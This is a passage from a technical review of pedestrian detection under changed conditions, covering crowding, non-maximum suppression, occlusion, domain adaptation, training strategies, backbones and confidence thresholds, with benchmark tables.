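A detector can lose accuracy in a crowd even if the light, weather and camera stay the same. People hide parts of one another, which leaves the network less to recognise. Even when it recognises two people who are close together, the step that removes duplicate boxes may delete the box around one of them.

### How crowded the datasets are

Hasan and colleagues counted 0.32 persons per image in Caltech, 6.5 in CityPersons, 9.2 in EuroCity Persons and 22.6 in CrowdHuman. The EuroCity figure is probably too high. Braun and colleagues counted about 201,400 pedestrians and riders in about 40,200 daytime images, or 5.0 per image. Hasan and colleagues' total is nearly the same, at 201,323 persons, but they divided it by only 21,795 images, which is closer to the size of the daytime training set. If they combined the person count for all daytime images with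 the image count for the training set, their EuroCity training images contained roughly 120,000 persons instead of 201,000.

CityPersons would then be the more crowded dataset, so denser crowds are unlikely to explain why detectors lose accuracy when they move from CityPersons to EuroCity Persons.

Crowding also varies within a dataset. EuroCity Persons averages 1.8 pedestrians per image in Leipzig and 9.5 in Lyon, so a detector that works well on the average image may do badly in the busiest city.

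### How suppression deletes real people

Non-maximum suppression works through a detector's overlapping boxes as follows:

1. Sort the boxes by confidence score.
2. Keep the box with the highest score.
3. Delete every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.
4. Repeat with the highest-scoring box that remains, until each box is either kept or deleted.

The procedure uses only the boxes and their scores, so it treats two equally overlapping boxes the same way whether they cover one person or two.

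Suppose two people have boxes of equal height, each 40 pixels wide, and one box is *d* pixels to the right of the other. Then:

IoU = (40 − *d*) / (40 + *d*)

Two boxes of equal size at the same height in the image have an IoU above 0.5 if their centres are less than a third of a box width apart, which is 13.3 pixels for boxes 40 pixels wide. Non-maximum suppression with a threshold of 0.5 then deletes the box with the lower score, and the benchmark counts a missed person. The wide boxes of CityPersons therefore make it slightly more likely that a neighbour's box is deleted than EuroCity's tight ones do.

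At about 25 metres from the EuroCity camera, 13 pixels span roughly 23 centimetres. Two adults standing shoulder to shoulder are further apart than that, so suppression mainly deletes detections of people who are partly behind someone else.

A higher suppression threshold keeps more boxes on neighbouring people but also leaves more duplicates. At a threshold of 0.7, suppression deletes one of the two boxes only if they are less than 7 pixels apart, so two people 10 pixels apart both keep their boxes. But if the detector draws two boxes 10 pixels apart on one person, suppression keeps both of those too, and one counts as a false positive.

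Braun and colleagues found that non-maximum suppression made both kinds of error at an IoU threshold of 0.5. It deleted correct detections of some people who were less than 40% hidden and therefore counted in the reasonable subset. It also left duplicate boxes on people in unusual poses. For example, if a man stretches out an arm, one box may include the arm and be 62 pixels wide, while another covers only his body and is 30 pixels wide. If the boxes are equally tall, their IoU is 0.48, which is below the threshold, so suppression keeps both.

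Duplicate boxes also make LAMR depend on crowding. If a detector leaves a second box on one person in fifty, it adds 0.04 false positives per image at Leipzig's density and 0.19 at Lyon's. Its LAMR would be worse in Lyon even if it handled each person equally well in both cities.

Suppression also ranks boxes by confidence, which is a poor guide to how well they fit. *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian with only the head visible. The network may classify the figure as a person with high confidence, but its estimate of where the body ends may be uncertain. The badly placed box can then have a high score and delete a better one. Wang and colleagues redesigned the final stage of the small detector YOLO11n so that, among other changes, it lowers the score of boxes with uncertain edges. The new stage raised AP on CityPersons from 59.6 to 61.3.

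### What hides people

Suppression is only part of the problem, because objects hide many people too. A different suppression threshold would probably do little to help detect someone standing alone behind a parked car. Feifel and colleagues used the pixel labels of the CityPersons validation images to sort people by what hid them. Of the 2,549 people they sorted, 438 were hidden by other people, 364 by objects or the image edge, and 130 by a combination.

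Errors increase quickly as less of a person is visible, according to published scores that Feifel and colleagues collected. The pedestrian detector CSP had a LAMR of 7.3 for people who were at least 90% visible, 10.4 for those 65 to 90% visible and 49.3 for those less than 65% visible. BGCNet scored 6.1, 8.0 and 43.9 for the same groups. The last group includes people who are almost completely hidden, so no detector could find all of them from a single image.

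Crowds can also make it unclear which person a detector has found. One box may overlap two annotated people by more than the required 0.5, but the benchmark counts it as a detection of only one of them. Feifel and colleagues therefore counted a clearly visible person as found if any box fitted well enough, even if that box fitted a hidden neighbour better.

Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden. Braun and colleagues noted that parked cars and other obstacles usually cover the lower body, so the training images contain few people with hidden heads. Their Faster R-CNN sometimes missed people whose heads were hidden. A detector trained on such streets could therefore do worse at a market where awnings and umbrellas cover people's heads, even if the same share of people is occluded.

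When Braun and colleagues raised the confidence threshold, posters and reflections made up a larger share of the remaining false alarms, because the detector gave many of them high scores. The team suggested using EuroCity's existing labels to train detectors to recognise posters and reflections as separate classes. This might help in shopping streets, but they did not test it.

### Training on hidden and small people

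Developers can choose which people a detector learns from. Braun and colleagues trained four versions of Faster R-CNN that differed only in the smallest and most hidden people in the training data. They treated everyone else as an ignore region. The scores are LAMR on the daytime test images:

| Minimum height in training | Maximum hidden share in training | Reasonable | Small | Occluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
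| 40 px | 40% | 7.4 | 23.4 | 50.8 |
| 20 px | 40% | 7.3 | 16.6 | 52.0 |
| 40 px | 80% | 7.9 | 24.1 | 34.2 |
| 20 px | 80% | 8.1 | 17.1 | 33.9 |

Adding heavily occluded people to the training data lowers LAMR on the occluded subset by 17 to 18 points but raises it on the reasonable subset by 0.5 to 0.8. Braun and colleagues had expected this kind of increase, because such examples can lead a detector to produce more false positives. If a car covers a woman up to the chest, most of her bounding box shows the car. A network trained to detect her from her head and shoulders may also mistake a round object above a car roof for a person.

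Adding small people to the training data lowers LAMR on the small subset by about 7 points and changes it on the reasonable subset by no more than 0.2 points.

For a detector in a car, finding many more hidden people is worth losing less than a point on the reasonable subset. But a team that wants to top a leaderboard ranked by that subset has a reason to leave hidden people out of the training data, so a good rank is weak evidence that a detector will work well on a crowded street.

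The final EuroCity Persons leaderboard shows less progress on hidden people than on the others:

| Daytime entry | Reasonable | Small | Occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (2019) | 10.1 | 19.6 | 38.1 |
| SPNet with cascade (2020) | 4.2 | 9.5 | 21.6 |
| Reduction | 58% | 52% | 43% |

Newer detectors do not seem to do much better than this. In 2026, George and colleagues' YOLO26x still scored 22 on heavily hidden people in daytime images, although the comparison is approximate because they used the validation images.

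### Small figures

A small figure gives the network little information because the backbone produces features on a grid much coarser than the image. If each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, a person 40 pixels tall and 14 pixels wide is five cells high and less than two cells wide.

Enlarging the image spreads a person over more cells. When Braun and colleagues enlarged the images by a factor of 1.3, LAMR fell from 23.4 to 17.1 on the small subset, but by only 1.3 points on the reasonable subset and 1.5 points on the occluded subset. The detector ran 66% faster without the enlargement.

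Detectors are also more likely to leave duplicate boxes on small figures. Two boxes 5 pixels apart on a person 34 pixels wide have an IoU of 0.74, so suppression removes one. On a person 14 pixels wide, the same offset gives an IoU of 0.47, so both boxes remain.

Resolution may explain a surprising result in Wang and colleagues' comparison of current small detectors. They trained and tested each on CrowdHuman and on CityPersons and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with recall in brackets:

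| Detector | CrowdHuman | CityPersons |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n | 79.2 (68%) | 59.6 (51%) |
| YOLO26n | 77.0 (67%) | 59.5 (50%) |
| D-FINE-N | 79.8 (68%) | 61.2 (52%) |
| YOLO11s | 81.4 (72%) | 63.1 (54%) |
| RT-DETR-R18 | 80.8 (70%) | 62.8 (53%) |

All five detectors find a larger share of the people in CrowdHuman than in CityPersons, although CrowdHuman images contain more than three times as many people. Wang and colleagues used inputs of 640 by 640 pixels, whereas CityPersons images are 2,048 pixels wide. Shrinking these images to 640 pixels wide leaves a 50-pixel person only about 16 pixels tall. The low recall on CityPersons is probably due more to this loss of detail than to crowding. A test at full resolution could confirm this.

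### Detectors without suppression

D-FINE and RT-DETR are transformer detectors that do not need a separate step to suppress duplicate boxes, because training pairs each person with only one query. If a second query predicts the same person, training treats its box as a false detection. The queries also exchange information inside the network, so a query can learn not to detect a person that another query already covers.

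Wang and colleagues' results suggest that one-to-one pairing does not solve the problem of crowding. RT-DETR-R18, which uses it, scores slightly below YOLO11s on both datasets despite having twice as many parameters. YOLO26n, which uses it too, does no better than the older YOLO11n. The networks differ in many other ways, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of suppression.

Dähling, Krebs and Zöllner (2025), in *CrowdQuery*, tested several transformers on STCrowd, a dataset of crowded pedestrian scenes, against a strong detector that uses suppression. This detector, CrowdDet, lets each proposed region predict several people and does not allow boxes from the same region to delete one another. Dähling and colleagues also listed published results on CrowdHuman:

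| Detector | Suppression | STCrowd AP | STCrowd LAMR | CrowdHuman AP | CrowdHuman LAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdDet | At the end | 89.6 | 30.7 | 90.7 | 41.4 |
| Deformable DETR | None | 89.6 | 39.5 | – | – |
| Iter-Def-DETR | None | 90.5 | 37.7 | 92.1 | 41.5 |
| CQ2D | None | 91.4 | 33.2 | – | – |
| DDQ | Inside the network | 90.0 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 39.7 |
| CQ2D++ | Inside the network | 92.3 | 31.4 | 94.0 | 39.0 |

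Dähling and colleagues' CQ2D extends Deformable DETR by estimating how densely people fill each part of the image and passing this estimate to the queries. A transformer's queries start out spread evenly over the image, and without the estimate the model has to learn to concentrate them where the people are. The estimate lowered LAMR on STCrowd by 6.3 points. CQ2D++ adds the same estimate to DDQ.

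On STCrowd, every transformer matches or beats CrowdDet on AP, but CrowdDet has the best LAMR. The two scores can rank detectors differently because LAMR only measures misses up to one false positive per image. With 22.6 people per image, a detector that finds 80% of them at that limit has about 18 correct detections and a precision of about 95%. AP also counts people the detector finds only at lower precision. The transformers seem to find more people overall but to produce more false positives with high scores.

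The CrowdHuman results do not support abandoning suppression either. Iter-Def-DETR has almost the same LAMR as CrowdDet, and the two transformers with lower LAMR, DDQ and CQ2D++, apply suppression between their layers.

One-to-one pairing can also leave duplicates. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Order Matters* that several queries often predict the same person with similar scores, especially in dense scenes. They added a module that orders the queries much as suppression would, with the highest-scoring query first and those closest to it next. A recurrent network, which processes items in sequence, then adjusts the queries without deleting any. This raised AP by 0.3 to 1.1 points on COCO, but COCO contains everyday photographs, so the gain on crowded streets may differ.

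Wu and colleagues also checked for remaining duplicates by applying ordinary suppression to a transformer's output and measuring whether AP rose. A developer could run the same check on images from a busier street to find out whether a detector that produced few duplicates on quiet streets still produces few there.

None of these experiments isolates crowding as a distribution shift. Researchers could test it by dividing EuroCity's daytime images by the number of people in them, then training one detector on quiet images and another on crowded ones, with the same number of people in each training set. The difference in the two detectors' accuracy on other crowded images would be the transfer loss. Researchers should also repeat the test after choosing a new suppression threshold for the detector trained on quiet images. If most of the loss disappeared, the detector could already recognise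 people in crowds, and changing the threshold would help more than labelling new images.

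## Training methods that reduce the loss

Developers can reduce the accuracy a detector loses in new scenes by changing its training data. The methods differ in the data they need. Labelled images from the new streets are expensive and unlabelled ones are much cheaper, but neither kind exists for weather that nobody has recorded yet.

The methods also differ in whether the detector sees the test conditions during training. A detector trained on foggy images may do well in fog, but its score there is no evidence of how it would handle kinds of weather that were not in its training data.

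| Method | What it needs | Test conditions still unseen? | Main scores available for |
|---|---|---|---|
| More images of the same kind | More labelled images | Depends on the new images | Pedestrians |
| Pre-training, then fine-tuning | Labelled images from the target | No | Pedestrians |
| Staged training | Large labelled datasets from elsewhere | Yes | Pedestrians |
| Adaptation | Unlabelled images from the target | No | Averages over classes |
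| Changed training images | Only the source images | Yes | Mostly averages over classes |
| Large-scale pre-training | A network trained on a huge image collection | Often unclear | Mostly averages over classes |

### More training images

As Braun and colleagues found with Faster R-CNN and SSD, LAMR falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of EuroCity training images. If a detector trained on *N* images scores LAMR(*N*), its score after training on *n* images is approximately:

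LAMR(*n*) ≈ LAMR(*N*) − *k* × log₂(*n* / *N*)

Each doubling of the training set lowers the Faster R-CNN's log-average miss rate (LAMR) by about 1.4 to 1.8 points. Doubling the roughly 24,000 daytime training images requires another 24,000, and the next doubling requires 48,000 more. This trend must eventually flatten, because otherwise the LAMR would fall from 9.4 to zero after five to seven doublings.

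Training sets of every size came from the same 31 cities as the test images, so the curve shows how much training on more people helps in those cities. Extra images may improve detection less in a city or season that the training set lacks.

Adding more images like those already in the training set would be a very inefficient way to remove a large loss. Braun and colleagues' detector, trained on daytime images, lost 14.8 points at night. Recovering that loss with daytime images alone would take at least 300 times as many, even if the extra images helped as much at night as by day, which is unlikely. Replacing some of the daytime images with night ones recovered most of the loss without enlarging the training set.

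*Descriptor* (2026), which presents a dataset of infrared street images, gives a recent example of a training set that is large but not varied. The dataset's developers fine-tuned the small detector YOLOv8n on each of several infrared datasets and tested each version on the others. LLVIP is far larger than most of these datasets, yet the detector trained on it did poorly on the others. A detector trained on a combination of datasets scored best on the ones in the combination, but those tests did not measure its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets.

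### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on labelled target images gives a detector the chance to learn the new camera, streets and labelling rules together. Braun and colleagues tested how much it helps to train on EuroCity Persons beforehand. The KITTI columns give average precision for pedestrians, where higher is better, and the CityPersons columns give LAMR, where lower is better:

| Training images | KITTI, easy | KITTI, moderate | KITTI, hard | CityPersons, reasonable | CityPersons, small | CityPersons, occluded |
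|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 80.8 | 72.3 | 62.6 | 17.2 | 38.9 | 52.0 |
| EuroCity Persons only | 73.9 | 68.7 | 61.4 | 22.5 | 41.2 | 53.7 |
| EuroCity Persons, then target | 85.6 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 14.9 | 30.0 | 44.8 |
| CityPersons, then KITTI | 83.6 | 77.5 | 68.5 | – | – | – |
| KITTI, then CityPersons | – | – | – | 17.2 | 37.7 | 49.5 |

The detector trained in both stages beats the target-trained reference in every column, with the largest gains for difficult pedestrians. AP rises by 4.8 points on KITTI's easy group and by 11.3 on its hard group. Small target datasets contain few examples of distant or half-hidden people, so a large first dataset helps most with these cases. On KITTI's official test images, whose annotations are secret, pre-training raised AP for the moderate group from 65.9 to 72.6.

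Pretraining on another dataset helps only if that dataset is good. Pretraining on KITTI, which covers only one city, did not change the score on the Reasonable subset of CityPersons.

Some of the benefit of fine-tuning on CityPersons may come from learning its fixed box shape, which can raise the score without improving safety. Box shape is a less likely explanation on KITTI, whose boxes are tight like EuroCity's. Fine-tuning still raised the EuroCity detector's AP on KITTI's moderate group from 68.7 to 80.8.

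The minimum number of labelled images needed is unclear. Both target datasets have thousands of training images, whereas the 441 hand-labelled night images in Bouzoulas and colleagues' Finnish experiment did not lower LAMR. Braun and colleagues did not report the fine-tuned detectors' scores on EuroCity images, so developers cannot tell how much accuracy the detectors lost on the streets they were first trained on.

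### Staged training without target images

Hasan and colleagues proposed in 2020 to train in stages without using the target. The detector first trains on a large, varied dataset that does not closely resemble the target, then on one that does. The table gives LAMR on the reasonable subset for the two detectors they tested most, both with the HRNet backbone except where marked:

| Training images | Cascade R-CNN on CityPersons | Cascade R-CNN on Caltech | CSP on CityPersons | CSP on Caltech |
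|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (reference) | 11.2 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 5.0 (ResNet-50) |
| EuroCity Persons | 10.9 | 8.1 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Wider Pedestrian | 16.0 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 3.4 |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | 9.7 | 2.5 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| CrowdHuman | 15.1 | 3.4 | 11.8 | 4.8 |
| CrowdHuman, then EuroCity Persons | 10.3 | 2.9 | 10.4 | 11.0 |

On both target datasets, Cascade R-CNN trained in two stages on Wider Pedestrian and EuroCity Persons outperforms the same detector trained on either of these sources alone or on the target itself. On CityPersons, the two-stage detector is 6.3 points better than the one trained on Wider Pedestrian alone, but only 1.2 points better than the one trained on EuroCity Persons alone.

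The method helped the light MobileNet backbone much more. Cascade R-CNN with MobileNet scored 19.1 on CityPersons (lower is better) after training on EuroCity Persons alone. With Wider Pedestrian as a first training stage, it scored 11.4, slightly better than its reference score of 12.0. A first stage with varied data may matter most for small networks that fit into a car's computer, although this result comes from one training run.

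A second training stage on EuroCity Persons made CSP less accurate on Caltech. Its LAMR rose from 3.4 to 8.6 when the first stage used Wider Pedestrian, and from 4.8 to 11.0 when it used CrowdHuman. Hasan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the gains held for all the detector families they tested, but CSP's scores in the same paper contradict this.

Nearly all the lost accuracy is on small figures. When EuroCity followed Wider Pedestrian as the second training stage, CSP's LAMR on Caltech rose from 3.0 to 12.0 for small persons and from 29.5 to 30.3 for heavily hidden people. When Hasan and colleagues added a third stage on Caltech's own images, LAMR on the "reasonable" subset recovered to 2.4, so CSP had probably not lost its ability to recognize people. It may have adjusted to the size, sharpness or box placement of people in EuroCity's much larger images, but no experiment separated these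 possibilities.

Hasan and colleagues also claimed that training in stages works better than merging the datasets. They cite rows of the 2022 table as results for merged training, but those rows are labelled as staged training, so the table does not support the comparison.

A third stage on the target also shows what the first two could not provide. These are Cascade R-CNN's scores on CityPersons:

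| Training images | Reasonable | Small | Heavily hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons only | 11.2 | 14.0 | 37.0 |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | 9.7 | 11.8 | 37.7 |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons, then CityPersons | 7.5 | 8.0 | 28.0 |

The detector got better at finding heavily occluded people only when its training included target images, which cut its LAMR for this group by almost 10 points. A developer who cares about detecting people stepping out between parked cars would therefore have a good reason to pay for local labels, even when the detector's main score already beats the reference.

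### Adaptation with unlabelled images

Driving a camera car through fog for a few days costs much less than labelling the images it records. Domain adaptation therefore trains the detector on labelled source images together with unlabelled target images, such as those recorded in fog.

Adversarial feature alignment is the classic approach, which *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild* (2018) brought to object detectors. Its detector is usually shortened to DA-Faster. A small extra network, the domain classifier, receives the backbone's features and guesses whether they come from a source or a target image. The classifier adjusts its weights to guess correctly, while the backbone adjusts its own to make the classifier fail. If *L*(det) is the detection error on the labelled source images and *L*(dom) is the classifier's error on all images, then the classifier minimises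 *L*(dom) and the backbone minimises:

*L*(det) − λ × *L*(dom)

The weight λ sets how strongly training pushes the backbone to remove information about an image's source from its features. A gradient reversal layer sits between the backbone and the classifier that predicts the source. It passes features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradients that pass back through it to the backbone.

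According to *Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Autonomous Driving under Foggy Weather* (2022), DA-Faster aligns features for the whole image and for each proposed region, and encourages the two alignments to be consistent. In fog, for example, the backbone might learn to rely less on fine texture, which fog removes, and more on outlines that remain visible.

Alignment can match the features of a pedestrian in fog to those of a lamp post in clear weather, because the classifier only compares source with target and the detection error is measured only on the source. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) warned in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detection across changed conditions, that strong alignment can erase differences a detector needs and make its boxes less accurate. Alignment can also do harm when the mix of objects differs, for example when one city has more pedestrians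 than another.

Most tests of these methods use Foggy Cityscapes, which avoids that last problem because its foggy images show the same people as the clear ones.

The table shows mAP on artificial fog from four comparisons. The scores without adaptation for the first three follow from the published scores and gains:

| Method | Without adaptation | With adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA-Faster, repeated in 2018 | 20.3 | 22.5 | 2.2 |
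| Strong-Weak alignment, 2018 | 20.3 | 34.3 | 14.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method, as compared in 2020 | 26.2 | 33.8 | 7.6 |
| Image and region alignment, 2024 | 51.9 | 54.9 | 3.0 |

The first two rows come from *Strong-Weak Distribution Alignment for Adaptive Object Detection* (2018), which also lists 27.6 as DA-Faster's published score. The method in the second row aligns small patches strongly and whole images weakly. Aligning the patches alone gave 27.9, so both alignments contributed. *Multi-adversarial Faster-RCNN for Unrestricted Object Detection* (2019) placed classifiers at several layers of the backbone, and its detector scored 6.4 points higher than DA-Faster.

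The second and third methods have final scores within half a point of each other, but *Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Object Detection using Forward-Backward Cyclic Adaptation* (2020) pointed out that one gained almost twice as much as the other. The two methods started from detectors of different quality, so neither the final score nor the gain alone ranks them fairly.

By 2024, detectors scored even higher without alignment. The baseline in *Align and Distill* reached 51.9, far above the best aligned detectors of 2018 to 2020, and alignment added only 3 points. Better networks and better ordinary training have probably improved detection in artificial fog more than alignment has, though the set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison. *Align and Distill* also found that no single form of alignment was best on all three of its datasets.

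Average AP across classes is misleading for persons. In the 2018 repetition of DA-Faster, AP rose from 3.0 to 10.9 for trains and from 4.1 to 19.6 for trucks, the two weakest classes. These two classes account for more than the whole gain in the average, because the other six fell by about a point on average, with persons falling from 24.1 to 23.4. Another alignment baseline in the same comparison raised the average by 7.2 points and AP for persons by 2.3.

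*Align and Distill* found larger gains from self-training than from alignment. In self-training, the detector labels the target images itself, keeps its more confident boxes and trains on them as if a person had drawn them. Deshmukh and colleagues warned that self-training can teach the detector to repeat its own errors. This is a particular concern for pedestrians in fog, because the people the detector misses get no box, and the missing boxes may do the same harm as the deleted labels in Braun and colleagues' experiment.

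After any form of adaptation, the test conditions are no longer new to the detector. Chakraborty and colleagues objected that scores after adaptation mix a detector's robustness with its access to data from the target conditions. This does not matter to a manufacturer preparing for a known city, but the detector may still fail in a kind of weather it has not adapted to.

### Changed training images

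If no target images exist, developers can vary the images they have. Michaelis and colleagues, for example, added copies of their training images that a style-transfer network had repainted, each in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Repainting changes the texture of coats and asphalt but keeps the outlines of pedestrians, so the detector cannot rely on texture and has to make more use of shape. The original labels still apply to the copies, so the method needs no new ones.

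Training on repainted copies of images improved detection in artificial fog, although the training images contained none. AP rose from 18.7 to 26.2 in the densest fog and from 30.2 to 32.2 in the thinnest. In clear images it barely changed, from 36.4 to 36.3. On COCO, however, the repainted copies lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.7 points.

The repainting raised scores by 7.5 points in dense artificial fog, but by at most 1.0 point on real images from BDD100K. One likely reason is that artificial fog mostly affects contrast and texture, which the repainting trains the detector to handle. All these scores are averages over object classes, so the benefit for detecting persons is unknown.

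Newer methods vary the style of images or features in more targeted ways. Several were tested on the Diverse Weather Dataset, which combines images from BDD100K, Foggy Cityscapes and a third source. The detector trains only on clear daytime images and is then tested in four other conditions. *DG-DETR* (2025) applied this test to the transformer detector RT-DETR. Its best version reached an mAP of 60.7 in clear daylight, 46.7 on clear nights, 42.4 in rain at dusk, 37.7 in fog and 25.0 in rain at night.

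*Style Evolving along Chain-of-Thought for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2025) uses language to guide style changes. *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) scored 3.8 points higher than it in rain at dusk with the same backbone, and reported gains for convolutional, transformer and diffusion-based detectors.

*GIFT* (2026) published one of the few results for persons. On clear nights, its detector had an AP of 72.6 for persons and an average of 63.3 over all classes, and the paper claims that both scores are higher than its competitors'. On rainy nights, the average fell to 49.9. That is twice the score of *DG-DETR*, but the two detectors may differ as much in their networks as in their training methods.

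None of these detectors trains on the four test conditions. But if research teams keep comparing their methods on the same four conditions, they will tend to publish methods that happen to suit those conditions. A weather dataset recorded after the methods were finished would be a stricter test.

### Backbones and large-scale pre-training

A better backbone can reduce the loss without any change to the street images. In 2022, Hasan and colleagues compared HRNet, a convolutional network, with Swin, a transformer, by using each as the backbone of Cascade R-CNN. They concluded that convolutional networks cope better with large shifts. The transfer losses in the table follow from their LAMR scores by subtraction:

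| Cross-dataset test | HRNet | Swin | HRNet, transfer loss | Swin, transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons→EuroCity Persons | 17.4 | 14.8 | +10.5 | +10.3 |
| EuroCity Persons→CityPersons | 10.9 | 10.2 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| CrowdHuman→Caltech | 3.4 | 10.1 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Wider Pedestrian→Caltech | 3.2 | 9.8 | −3.0 | +1.8 |
| CrowdHuman→CityPersons | 15.1 | 16.7 | +3.9 | +7.5 |
| Wider Pedestrian→CityPersons | 16.0 | 13.9 | +4.8 | +4.7 |
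| CrowdHuman→EuroCity Persons | 17.9 | 21.1 | +11.0 | +16.6 |
| Wider Pedestrian→EuroCity Persons | 16.1 | 18.1 | +9.2 | +13.6 |

Swin does better than HRNet when the training and test datasets both come from European car cameras. With CrowdHuman or Wider Pedestrian as the training set, HRNet does better in five of the six tests. The exception is training on Wider Pedestrian and testing on CityPersons, where Swin does better, although Hasan and colleagues wrote that HRNet won in all settings.

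The two largest gaps between Swin and HRNet are both on Caltech and may have little to do with the size of the shift. Even after training on Caltech, Swin had a worse LAMR there, at 8.0 compared with HRNet's 6.2. After training on CrowdHuman, Swin's LAMR on Caltech's small persons was 37.2, compared with HRNet's 11.2. Swin seems to have had trouble with tiny figures in low-resolution images.

Swin gained little from extra training data. Training on Wider Pedestrian and EuroCity Persons before CityPersons improved HRNet's score on CityPersons from 11.2 to 7.5, but Swin's only from 9.2 to 8.9. Hasan and colleagues suggested that researchers had not yet found the best training settings for transformers such as Swin. If so, better settings might have removed this weakness since.

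Later results are mixed. *Style Evolving along Chain-of-Thought* reported that a Swin backbone made its method more accurate, including in conditions absent from training. *Style-Adaptive Detection Transformer for Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection* (2025) first tested DINO, a successor to DETR, without its own method added. DINO alone beat the best earlier result in rain at dusk by 2.5 points of mAP but did worse than expected in rain at night. This resembles the 2022 pattern, in which the transformer did well under moderate shifts and badly under large ones.

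Large-scale pre-training affects robustness more than the choice of architecture does. *DINOv3* (2025) is a transformer backbone with 7 billion parameters, unrelated to the DINO detector. It learned from unlabelled images by self-supervision, which means the training task comes from the images themselves. Its developers left the backbone unchanged and trained only a detector with 100 million parameters on top. This detector set a new record on COCO and had a pronounced lead on COCO-O, which tests the same kinds of objects in unusual appearances and contexts. So a transformer can be very robust if it has learned from enough images. But COCO-O does not test pedestrian detection in traffic, and this backbone is far larger than those in current real-time detectors.

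A detector trained on images with text can still score well below one adapted to the new conditions. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) tested Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, on Foggy Cityscapes without further training and reported an mAP of 34.3. A detector with the same Swin backbone scored 52.9 after adapting to unlabelled foggy images with Grounding DINO's help. Part of this gap comes from the adapted detector having learned the labels and streets of Cityscapes, so the gap does not measure the effect of fog alone.

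These results show that convolutional networks can't be assumed to be the better choice, but they do not overturn the 2022 finding for pedestrians. None of the newer studies repeated the tests in which detectors trained on CrowdHuman and Wider Pedestrian were run on street images, and most report averages over several classes. A study still needs to train Cascade R-CNN on those two datasets with HRNet, Swin and a small self-supervised transformer as backbones, tune the settings for each, and measure LAMR on EuroCity Persons, where the images are sharp enough that low resolution would not affect the comparison as it could on Caltech.

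## Confidence thresholds under changed conditions

A vehicle's detector uses a confidence threshold that its developers chose beforehand, usually on validation images. LAMR and mAP don't test this choice, because the scoring software tries every threshold on the test images. To find the miss rate at 0.1 FPPI, it uses whichever threshold produces 0.1 FPPI on those images. If all confidence scores drop after dark, the software uses lower thresholds, but the car keeps its old one.

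### One curve, two miss rates

Take the invented detector used earlier to explain LAMR. Suppose that every score is 0.2 lower at night than by day, for people and false detections alike. The detections stay in the same order, so the curve of miss rate against FPPI does not change:

| FPPI | Miss rate | Threshold by day | Threshold at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
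| 1 | 7% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

LAMR is about 17% both by day and at night. But a car with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.7 misses 17% of people by day and 40% at night. Its false detections fall from one in ten images by day to one in a hundred at night, so judged by false detections alone, the system would appear to work better at night.

Lowering the night threshold to 0.5 would remove the whole loss in this example. Real darkness also makes some people hard to tell from the background. This changes the curve, so adjusting the threshold cannot remove the resulting loss.

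### Choosing a threshold

AP is no help in choosing a threshold. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, pointed out that AP is highest when the detector keeps every box, however low its score. They used the localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error instead:

LRP = (FP + FN + sum of the hits' localisation errors) / (FP + FN + TP)

A hit's localisation error is 0 for a perfect box and close to 1 for a box that barely passes the IoU threshold. If a detector produces 10 false positives, 20 misses and 80 hits with an average localisation error of 0.2, its LRP is (10 + 20 + 80 × 0.2) / 110, or 42%. Misses and false positives both raise LRP, so the best confidence threshold lies between the extremes.

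The best threshold also depends on the detector. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) found the lowest LRP on COCO at a threshold near 0.7 for Faster R-CNN but near 0.3 for ATSS, a one-stage detector. At these thresholds, each detector produced about six boxes per image. A common threshold of 0.5 would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

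Oksuz and colleagues then tested thresholds chosen on one dataset by applying them to another. They trained Faster R-CNN on nuImages, a driving dataset, and used its validation images to choose a threshold for each object class. LRP was 54.3 on those images and 73.1 on 45,000 images from BDD100K. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), the detector missed 58.1% of the objects in BDD100K, but only 13.2% of its detections were false. Badly placed boxes probably do not explain the misses, because a match required an IoU of only 0.1. The imbalance suggests that the thresholds were too high for BDD100K, although its images may also be harder.

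Kuzucu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the threshold by testing one Deformable DETR detector on the same Cityscapes images with two sets of thresholds. The LRP error was 57.2 with thresholds chosen on other Cityscapes images and 60.3 with thresholds chosen on BDD100K. They attributed the 3.1-point increase to the thresholds. On COCO, thresholds chosen on a different photo collection raised the error by 4.2 points.

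### Calibrated confidence scores

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, and Mahin and colleagues measured it on ACDC.

*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) reported that the calibration error of an R-FCN detector on COCO depended strongly on where the object was in the image. A detector that is well calibrated on average might therefore give misleading confidence scores to people entering the frame from the side.

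Oksuz and colleagues objected that this error ignores how well the boxes fit. Two detectors can be right equally often even if one places its boxes much better. Their localisation-aware calibration error therefore uses the following gap for each group of boxes with similar scores:

gap = |mean confidence − precision × mean IoU of the hits|

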